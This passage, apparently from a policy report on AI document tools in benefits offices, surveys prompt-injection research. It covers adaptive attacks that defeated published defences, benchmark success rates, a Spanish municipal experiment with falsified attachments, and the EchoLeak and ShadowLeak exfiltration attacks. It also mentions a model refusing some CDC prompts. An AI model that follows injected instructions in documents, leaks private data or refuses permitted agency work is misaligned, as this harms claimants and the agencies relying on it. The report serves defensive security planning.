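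The second premise correctly describes how current models work, but it does not establish how often they fail, because a model can learn to treat two kinds of text differently even if nothing in its design forces it to. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) goes further than the NCSC and calls prevention impossible in the general case, though he notes that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A commenter on his post objected that nobody has proved prevention impossible, and that a future model could use a design that keeps trusted and untrusted text apart. Such a design would not contradict David C, whose claim is about current models. Agencies are connecting current models, so the third premise is the one to test.

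### Training models to rank instructions

Software that uses an LLM can label each part of the prompt as coming from the developer, the user or an outside document. Developers then train the model to prioritize instructions from these sources in that order, an approach called an *instruction hierarchy*. This training needs many examples of attacks, which human testers produce slowly.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a way to automate this testing. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and several defending models against each other. The attacker was rewarded when an injection worked, and the defenders were rewarded when they resisted it and still finished their task. On a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6,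 and the strongest version of that model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

Its successor resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. Failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. Training has taught these models much of the distinction that their design lacks, but it has not made the distinction absolute, which is consistent with the NCSC's third premise.

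### Marking untrusted text

Marking is easier than training because an agency can do it without changing the model. The program that assembles the prompt puts special characters around or between the words of a document, and the model's instructions explain what they mean. One widely tested version is *spotlighting*.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found that marking text with spotlighting did little to reduce the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. The rate fell from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not fall for Kimi K2.5. Switching from DeepSeek V3.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have lowered the rate far more than spotlighting did.

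### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Earlier tests of marking had been much more encouraging, mainly because they used old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem by testing 12 published defences with attacks that adjust to each defence. Most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The study's 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

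These adaptive methods repeatedly generate an attack text, run it against the defended model, score the result and use the score to generate a better text. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, and in another the attacking model learns from each score. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting had held the success rate of a standard set of attacks to about 1%, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, which combines training with strictly separating instructions from data in the prompt, failed in every case the researchers tried. Filters that scan text for attacks did slightly better, with one of them, PIGuard, holding the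 success rate to 71%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

An ordinary claimant could not repeat these attacks. The researchers had large computing budgets, and in some tests they could see the filter's confidence score after every attempt. A claimant sees only the decision letter, weeks later. But the human participants also had limited information, and they collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected subset, compared with 69% for the automated search. The study shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks, which suppliers often quote, is weak evidence of safety.

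### Tests of newer models

Dziemian and colleagues gathered their evidence from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant sorting a user's email. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

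Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned the most transferable attacks into a benchmark that measures the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. For Claude Fable 5.1, the chance was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. With 15 attempts, it was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most models from other developers. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models are much harder to attack than those of a year ago, and the choice of model makes a large difference.

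These scores go out of date. In July 2026 Schneier quoted 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts. The later system cards give 4.8% and 27.0% for the same models, probably because Gray Swan had updated the benchmark with newer attacks. An agency that copies a score into a risk assessment should record the benchmark version.

Other 2026 tests were less reassuring. In *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attacks on agents succeeded across models from several families, and newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The test closest to government paperwork is *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which planted injections in industrial documents that models used for jobs such as customs classification and procurement. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. Falsification, where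 the attacker wants a wrong value in the output, was the most successful type of attack in every job, with success rates from 74% to 97%.

The Gray Swan benchmark tests whether an attacker can make an agent take a harmful action, such as sending out private data or deleting files. A benefits tool that only reads documents and proposes values is more exposed to falsification, which *When the Spec Sheet Lies* measured. A good Gray Swan score is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist falsification.

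### A Spanish experiment on a municipal aid tool

The most direct evidence about government casework comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026). The three researchers, from the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain, built a tool much like the one in the benefits office. It reads an application and its attachments, then gives an officer a summary, extracted data, a decision about where to send the file, and a checklist with a proposal on eligibility. The researchers used the real rules of three aid schemes in a partner municipality: a housing allowance for young people, a grant to help small businesses go digital, and emergency social aid. Spanish agencies already use similar tools. Red.es, a public body that runs digital programmes, uses generative AI to summarise and check the technical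 reports that support claims under one of its grant schemes.

The attacker in the experiment is a member of the public who can only submit an application. The researchers combined six goals with five delivery routes: visible free text, form fields, the body of an attachment, hidden text or file properties, and table cells. They wrote each combination in five styles, such as a blunt command, a false claim of authority or a plausible pretext. They ran the resulting 150 attacks against four models under five defence conditions, for 3,000 runs in all. They also ran 1,000 honest applications to see how much the defences interfered with legitimate ones.

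The models were lightweight versions from DeepSeek, Qwen, Google and Mistral. The researchers tested them with no defence and with three defences, used separately and all together. The first inserted markers between the words of the applicant's text, the second delimited that text and told the model to rank instructions above it, and the third screened it for suspicious passages. An ordinary program worked out the correct result for each case from the applicant's official declarations. A second program and an LLM decided whether each attack had worked.

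The number of successes for each goal, out of 100 attacks in each condition, was as follows.

| Attacker's goal | No defence | Marking | Delimiting | Screening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Extract internal decision rules | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Falsify the summary | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
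| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Obtain an unjustified proposal of eligibility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **All attacks** | **15.8%** | **11.5%** | **10.8%** | **5.3%** | **2.3%** |
| **Honest cases handled correctly** | **80.5%** | **59.0%** | **78.0%** | **80.5%** | **59.0%** |

The combined defences cut the overall success rate from 15.8% to 2.3%, but almost all of the improvement was in attacks that misrouted the file, inserted payment details or extracted rules. Those attacks succeeded 81 times without defences and twice with all of them. Attacks that falsified the summary or the checklist succeeded 14 times without defences and 12 times with them. An agency that looked only at the overall rate would miss how little the defences did against falsified summaries and checklists.

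The difference is probably that to misroute a file, the attacker has to give the model an order, such as to treat the application as a duplicate, and an order looks out of place in a payslip. Falsifying a summary only takes a plausible number in an attachment. The researchers found that most of the successful cases worked this way, with the true income or length of residence replaced by one that met the rules. None of the defences checked whether a number in the summary came from the official form or from an attachment, which the researchers call a *provenance gap*.

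The paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis because the evidence on summaries is weak. That evidence rests on 30 successes in 500 attacks (6.0%), and the true rate may be lower because the LLM judge tended to overcount successes for this goal. For the checklist goal, the judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* also found that falsification is hard to defend against, but its attack success rates are more than ten times higher. This may be because the Spanish tool also had the applicant's true figure in an official field, which the model could use instead. When a figure appears in only one document, as a payslip amount often does, the model has nothing to compare it with.

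### Success rates and harm

The researchers also scored each successful attack from 0 to 4 for the harm it would cause if the officer acted on the output. Misrouting succeeded most often but averaged 1.0. Inserting false payment details and extracting internal rules both averaged 4.0, although they succeeded about half as often as misrouting. Attempts to get unjustified eligibility almost never succeeded but scored 3.0. When the researchers weighted success by harm, inserting false payment details ranked first and misrouting ranked well below it.

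This ranking depends heavily on the scoring rules, which give a 4 to any false payment detail or leaked rule and count a misrouted file as an error with no direct material consequence. But a file wrongly sent to the archive could leave someone who has applied for emergency aid without money for weeks. Still, for the benefits office, an attack that changes a bank account number matters more than one that garbles a summary paragraph, even if it works less often.

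The harm scores are also based on the assumption that the officer acts on the wrong output. No real officers took part, so the experiment did not measure how many manipulated proposals they would have caught. *Automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough, could make the harm more likely, though Cisneros-González and colleagues note that studies do not show public officials uniformly deferring to machines.

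### The price of the defences

Marking the applicant's text reduced the share of honest cases that the tool handled correctly from 80.5% to 59.0%. The combined condition, which included marking, had the same score. The strongest protection therefore introduced errors into about one in five honest cases. The measure is strict, because one wrong checklist entry makes the whole case count as wrong. But officers would have to find and correct those entries, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

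Marking does not always lower performance this much. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, DeepSeek V3.1 completed 97.8% of ordinary tasks with spotlighting and 94.4% without it. The Spanish researchers put markers between words, which seems to have made the text harder for the models to read. Screening did not lower performance in their test and accounted for most of the reduction in misrouting. But it was a simple filter tested against a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that someone trying to evade it would often succeed.

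The choice of model mattered as much as the defences. Across all conditions, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the most resistant of the four models and 15.1% against the least. Instructions placed in visible free text worked 12.5% of the time and those in the body of an attachment 11.5%, but those in hidden text and file properties worked only 4.7% of the time. Stripping hidden text from uploads is sensible, but it would have left the most effective routes open.

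The researchers represented each attachment as a text record rather than a real PDF or Word file, which let them study the model without errors from scanning and text extraction. Real files could make attacks easier, for instance if a layout confuses the extraction program, or harder, if scanning drops the hidden text. The researchers did not connect the tool to live casework.

### What 2.3% means for a repeated attacker

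If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each malicious application has an independent 2.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 30 works is 1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50, whether one attacker sends them all or 30 people send one each. A 2.3% success rate would be excellent for a junk mail filter, but it is poor protection for a payment system that accepts applications from anyone.

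Treating attack attempts as independent is a simplification. The researchers ran the models on a setting that removes most of the randomness, so sending the same file twice would usually give the same result. The 2.3% is a share of 150 different attacks across four models, not the chance that any given attack will work, and it averages over attacks with different goals. If each attempt to falsify the checklist had a 7% chance of success, 30 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts to change payment details never succeeded against the combined defences, but with only 100 attempts the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, 30 independent attempts would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once.

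Treating repeated attacks as independent can overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. A Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 found a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 on coding tasks show a wider gap. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.05% of attempts succeeded with the company's detection software switched on. If every attempt had had the same chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios. It did so in only 18, with an average of about nine successes in each.

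Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so the formula overstates the danger for tasks that are hard to attack and understates it for easy ones. An office cannot tell in advance which kind it has. The formula also leaves out learning by attackers. An attacker who notices which wording produced a higher award can reuse and share it, and later attempts will then succeed far more often than the first.

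Injections at the benefits office would still be rare compared with ordinary mistakes, but attackers would choose which cases went wrong and in whose favour. If one application in 1,000 carried an injection and 2.3% of those worked, about five attacks a year would succeed, compared with the 48,000 wrong values that a tool with 98% accuracy would propose.

### Injection and lying

Injection, in which text in a document manipulates the model, is different from the older problem of claimants lying on benefit forms. Suppose a claimant earns £1,300 a month. If she writes £300 on the form, she has lied, and a caseworker who reads it will see the false figure. If she writes £1,300 and adds text to an attachment that makes the model report £300, the form is accurate but the model's summary is wrong. A careful caseworker who read every page would probably not be fooled, because the text works only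 on the model.

The distinction affects what the office should do. It can check for a lie by comparing the claimant's figure with payroll or tax records, as it did before it had the tool. To check for an injection, it can also compare the model's output with the form the claimant filled in. A lie appears in the declaration the claimant signed, but the only trace of an injection may be in an attachment that someone else prepared.

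Cisneros-González and colleagues made the same distinction. Their attacks never altered the official fields, and an attack counted as a success only when the model's output differed from those fields. The distinction is less clear for falsified summaries. An attached letter that states a false income may contain no instruction, and a person could believe it too. Whether the letter counts as an injection or a forged document depends on whether the office treats the form or the attachment as the authoritative record, and many offices have never had to decide.

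### Attacks outside the laboratory

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known patterns of injected text, added results from two services that scan the internet, and checked the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Some were meant to improve a person's or product's reputation, and others to protect a site's content from AI or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. The intended targets included customer-support agents and hiring tools.

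Most of these injections were crude. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and many only told the model to ignore its instructions and write something irrelevant. When the researchers tested them on 13 models, at most 8% worked, and that was in smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, such as the tags that separate a heading from a comment. The benefits office's tool loses this structure because it turns everything into plain text, as document tools often do.

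The study could find only injections that match known patterns, so it would have missed a plausible false number, the attack that the Spanish defences failed to stop. It also covered public web pages, not confidential documents such as benefits applications. It shows that people already write many injections, but not how often they send them to public agencies.

OpenAI has shown that attacks can also succeed against a live system. Its researchers gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in the company's office, and let it practise on a simulated copy. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the stakes were small. But GPT-Red was not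 given the agent's underlying model or full design, and what it learned from the copy still worked on the real machine. A benefits office would be similarly exposed if an attacker could buy or imitate its AI tool, which is easier when many agencies buy from the same supplier.

The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) judges that the attacks are "likely an increasing threat" to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments because these governments have adopted generative AI widely, the technology is susceptible, and attackers intend to target it. The 2026 tests support the claim of susceptibility well. For the claim about attackers' intent, the report relies on open-source reporting that they are already testing injections to steal information, gain access to systems and stay inside them. Such attacks go well beyond a false income on one claim, and whether they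 succeed depends largely on which systems and accounts the hijacked model can reach.

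## What an AI component is allowed to reach

Suppose the benefits office runs two tools on the same model. One reads a single application and proposes values for its 12 fields. The other can search the whole document store and send email. A sentence hidden in a payslip could hijack either tool. The first tool could then propose wrong values for one claim, which a caseworker might still catch. The second could find other claimants' bank details and email them to the attacker.

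The NCSC tells developers to judge the impact of a prompt injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. A better model makes a successful attack less likely but does not change that worst case. In OpenAI's tests, the failure rate against indirect attacks fell about 18-fold from one model to its successor. Limiting the assistant to the application a caseworker has open, instead of all 200,000 that arrive in a year, would cut the number of applications an attacker could reach by a factor of 200,000. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one answer can carry the contents of only a few files, though an attacker with access to the whole store can choose which ones.

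Access also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes, since an agent that misreads an instruction can only change records its account can write to.

### The confused deputy

Giving a program more rights than its users have was a problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes it with a "nearly true story" from about a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

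Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in the company's own directory, so they gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for the debugging notes. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records, and the company lost them.

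Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote debugging notes was correct when the engineers wrote it, and became wrong only when they gave the compiler a new permission. The obvious repairs failed. The engineers could not block the compiler from writing to other directories, because customers had good reasons to want files written there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone created a new sensitive file.

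He thought the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It drew some authority from the customer who ran it and some from its own permission, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given request. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for whether a program could open a file eventually contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

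Hardy preferred what computer scientists call a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it another for the file that should receive the notes. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have the notes written there.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate applies the rule to which resources an agent can use, what it can do with them and for how long. It recommends passwords and keys that expire when the job is done. The benefits office's document tool would be able to read only one application's files, for the minute or so it takes to process them, and write only draft values for that claim. The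 guidance's examples of agents with too much access are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the user who asks, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Least privilege would have protected Tymshare's billing records if it had let the compiler write only to the statistics file. But as Hardy points out, a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file as the place for debugging notes. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but users can still lead it to misuse the access it has.

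### A procurement agent with too many rights

The guidance from the Five Eyes agencies includes a hypothetical case in which an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and gains all of that agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

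The logs delay discovery because they look legitimate, showing a trusted agent approving payments as it is meant to. The entries are accurate, but they record which account acted, not whose request led to the action. An investigator would also need the text the agent read just before each payment. The benefits office has the same gap wherever several programs share a service account.

Logs can also be wrong. Microsoft's Copilot assistant drew criticism in September 2025 after a glitch "allowed false audit logs", according to GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft*.

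### Why old systems make least privilege difficult

An agency can easily write a least-privilege rule for a new AI agent, but its old systems may have no way to enforce it. The benefits office's mainframe lets a user either read every claim or read and change every claim. This has worked tolerably for human staff, because caseworkers mostly open the claims assigned to them and a manager may notice an odd search. Neither check applies to an AI agent, and the office must give it access to every claim even if it needs to read only one.

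Giving the program the office's shared service account would be worse, because of the rights that account has accumulated. The guidance warns that attackers can steal keys and passwords that are left unchanged, shared between agents or poorly protected, and this account's password is both old and shared. The guidance also warns that when software checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can keep using an approval that should have lapsed. A batch program that logs in at six in the evening and stays logged in until morning works this way.

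In old file stores, more people can open the files than anyone intended. An administrator gives all staff access to a folder during a reorganisation, and nobody removes that access afterwards. People change jobs and keep their old access rights.

Weak separation between networks lets a problem in one system spread to others. In another scenario from the guidance, an organisation connects an outside scheduling tool to a customer support agent. An attacker compromises the tool, uses the agent to reach customers' accounts, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An old system that trusts every computer on the internal network would be similarly exposed.

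### From access on paper to access by asking

These problems matter even when nobody attacks the office. Suppose it has 900 staff and turns on the search assistant in its office suite. In 2014 its fraud team saved interview notes in a folder in the shared document store. The team worked in two buildings, so whoever created the folder gave all staff read access. The folder is six levels down, and its files have names like "notes_final2". All 900 can open it, but perhaps ten know it exists.

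A caseworker preparing for an appointment asks the assistant what the office knows about the claimant. The search software searches everything the caseworker's account can open and finds the interview notes. The summary mentions that a neighbour once accused the claimant of working while on benefits. The caseworker was not looking for this, and the summary may omit that the fraud team found nothing. Another employee could use the assistant to ask the same question about a former partner.

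The assistant has not exceeded anyone's permissions, but the folder had been protected only because it was hard to find, and the assistant removed that protection without anyone deciding that it should. The NHS *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for staff who manage information, says that Copilot applies an organisation's existing security and privacy controls, and that organisations are responsible for monitoring their own settings. Every old mistake in those settings therefore also affects what the assistant can reach.

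Microsoft has a feature that hides chosen sites from Copilot, and Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends it to every organisation that pays for Copilot. The feature helps only if someone knows which sites to choose, and they would probably miss the fraud team's folder.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal sites and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

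It was a *zero-click* attack, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or file. It took effect when the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot then placed the attacker's text in the same prompt as the organisation's internal documents. The model followed the instructions in the email, and displaying its answer sent internal data to the attacker's server.

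The discoverers' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), calls this an *LLM scope violation*, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares it to an ordinary program getting a more privileged program to open protected files, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Copilot had all the employee's rights and used them to follow instructions from an email that had no rights inside the organisation.

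A second boundary failed because the answer could trigger a request to a server outside the organisation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into an outside email, Copilot's access to internal content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out. In a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, the programmer Simon Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to hostile text and a means of sending data out. A benefits office that gave its correspondence team an AI assistant would have all three from the first day, because the team reads letters from strangers, looks up private records and writes back.

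Microsoft's defences included a filter for injected instructions and limits on links and on the sites that Copilot's page could contact, but the researchers got past each of them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak* that least privilege would have been more reliable. If email from unknown outside senders never feeds answers about internal projects, the attack fails however the attacker words it. They worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so their argument is based on the system's design and has not been tested.

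Microsoft's notice describes the flaw as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry, shows that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft classed the flaw as affecting resources outside the security scope of the vulnerable component, and the database did not.

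Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real organisation. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published the notice on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. According to Ravia, they probably could not have prevented the attack earlier, since the researchers knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped it.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced a control that keeps email from outside senders out of Copilot's answers. It is off by default, and Microsoft has moved the start of its general release from July 2026 to January 2027, according to *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). The control suits a company whose sensitive work is mostly internal. At a benefits office, it would exclude email from claimants, landlords and employers, which is what staff most want help with.

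Fixing EchoLeak did not end this type of flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot disclosure flaw that, like EchoLeak, was rated 9.3 and required no user action. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a third, which Microsoft described in the same words as EchoLeak. The third scored 7.1, partly because it required user action. Neither entry records any exploitation.

### The Copilot labelling bug

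The second Copilot case had no attacker. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can put a label such as "Confidential" on an email. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation that labelled content can remain available to Copilot Chat and Teams. To exclude it, an organisation must add a *data loss prevention* policy, a rule about what software may do with labelled material.

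Some organisations had done this correctly, and Copilot Chat summarised their confidential emails anyway. The fault affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders from at least 21 January 2026, but Microsoft did not issue an alert (CW1226324) until 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft found an error in its code and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem. Microsoft said in the alert only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages", and the alert went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. On 19 February Microsoft was still waiting for the fix to reach every customer. In the UK, the NHS support portal reposted the alert.

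An administrator who checked the settings during those weeks would have found nothing wrong, so the fault could be discovered only by testing what Copilot returned. Office365ITPros ran such a test after the fix arrived, sending a confidential email about a made-up "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The site thought Microsoft should have run this easy test before release, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items.

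Microsoft replied that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." That is probably true. By Microsoft's account, the user had written the emails and stored them in their own folders, and no report has shown one person receiving another's mail.

But the policy restricted Copilot's access to confidential email, not the author's. An organisation with such a policy may have promised a court or another agency that no AI tool would process the material. If so, the bug broke that promise no matter who saw the summary. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". The settings did, but they failed to stop Copilot from processing the email.

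The reply also covers only the moment when Copilot shows its answer. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that the affected folders presumably held whole threads, including messages from other people. If a caseworker pastes a summary of such a thread into a case note, the label may not go with it, and colleagues without access to the emails can read the note. The bug also increased what an attack like EchoLeak could have stolen, because a hijacked Copilot can leak only what it can read. There is no evidence that either happened, but Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations.

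EchoLeak received a near-maximum severity score, but it was fixed before the public knew of it and harmed no known customer. The labelling bug caused much less alarm, even though it led the AI to process customers' confidential email against their instructions for weeks. No customer setting would have stopped EchoLeak, so the product's design had to provide the protection. Customers affected by the labelling bug had already switched on the right setting, but they needed to check regularly that it worked.

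### Inherited risk or new risk

Security specialists disagree about whether such cases need their own discipline. In the opinion article *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (2026), Cosgrove argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The fraud team's folder supports this view, since its permissions had been wrong for years before the assistant was added. So does Hardy's paper, which described the confused deputy decades before chatbots built on language models existed.

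Guidance from the Five Eyes agencies calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advises organisations to manage them within their existing cyber security frameworks. Agencies already have staff and procedures for controlling accounts, monitoring networks and responding to incidents. A separate AI security team might review the model carefully without checking the service account it runs under.

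Others argue that language models add a kind of weakness that ordinary controls do not cover. Reddy and Gujral point out that EchoLeak made ordinary content work as a command, whereas traditional attacks exploit flaws in code. An access check tests whether an account may open a file, and in EchoLeak the account had permission. Ravia adds that precise names for new weaknesses are useful. Once programmers had distinguished stack overflows, a memory error, from other buffer overflows, they could build a protection that blocks most stack overflows.

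ShadowLeak, a related attack that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's research agent search the user's inbox and send the results to an attacker's web address. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's own network monitoring might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that the attack had victims.

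EchoLeak was also partly an ordinary failure, because the attack depended on gaps in how Copilot's web page handled links and outside images, which web developers have long known how to control. Willison regards it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The Five Eyes guidance emphasizes existing frameworks but acknowledges that security tools for agents have gaps, standards are immature, and controls designed for people do not always suit agents.

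The disagreement is about whether Hardy's remedy still works. In his story, the compiler received the customer's file name separately from the company's instructions, so engineers could attach the customer's authority to the file name and the company's authority to the instructions. A language model receives the agency's instructions and an outsider's email by the same route, and nothing in its output marks which parts came from which source. Capabilities can limit what the model has access to, but they cannot make it use each one only for the person who supplied it.

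The new weakness only gives attackers a new way to use rights the agency had already granted to an account. Agencies with old systems can probably prevent more harm by reducing those rights, which they control, than by waiting for models that cannot be confused. But an ordinary access review would not have caught EchoLeak, because the attack would have worked even if every employee had exactly the right permissions. A review of an AI component also has to establish who can supply the text it processes.

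The labelling bug fits the first position better, since it was an ordinary programming error in a product that happened to contain a model. But ordinary cyber security gave customers little protection from it, because the code enforcing their policy was Microsoft's. Harry Mylonas, a specialist in governance on Amazon's cloud platform, told The Stack that in such a service "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push".

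## AI models that change after approval

A supplier can keep changing an AI tool after an agency has tested it, approved it and begun to rely on it. A *silent model change* is a change in the behaviour of an AI component that its operator did not choose and was not clearly told about. The approval formally remains in place, but the tool may no longer behave as it did when tested.

### How a tool changes unnoticed

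Suppose the benefits office tested and approved its document tool in March, and in October the tool starts leaving second jobs out of some summaries. Nobody at the office has modified it. Several changes could be responsible.

| What changed | How it could happen at the benefits office | Would fixing the model version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a name | The tool asks for the supplier's "standard" model, and the supplier points that name at a newer version | Yes |
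| The supplier's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) or filters | The supplier tells the model to keep answers short | No |
| The search index, the catalogue that search software uses to find passages | The supplier rebuilds the index, and an old payslip now ranks above the new one | No |
| A default setting | An update to the case system starts adding its own AI summaries | No |
| The model's availability | The supplier retires the version the office tested and sends requests to its successor | No |

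Filters alone can determine whether an agency gets an answer. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to allow the agency's work. Anthropic's version for national security customers has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything. The order does not suggest that a sudden change caused the refusals, but a supplier that can loosen a filter for one customer can also tighten it for all its customers.

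Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, warn policymakers that suppliers often enable language-model tools by default, under terms that can change without notice. Model providers usually announce when they will retire a model, but the notice may go to the company that built the tool and never reach the office that uses it.

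A patch to ordinary software normally comes with a version number and release notes, and an administrator can often install it on a test machine first. If the notes describe a repair to the printing function, the administrator tests printing. A new language model replaces the old one completely, so its supplier cannot list the payslips it will now read differently. The supplier can publish average scores, but a benefits office has to test for itself how well the new model reads handwritten letters from landlords. This difference is smaller for cloud software, whose suppliers also update ordinary features without asking customers.

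### Documented changes

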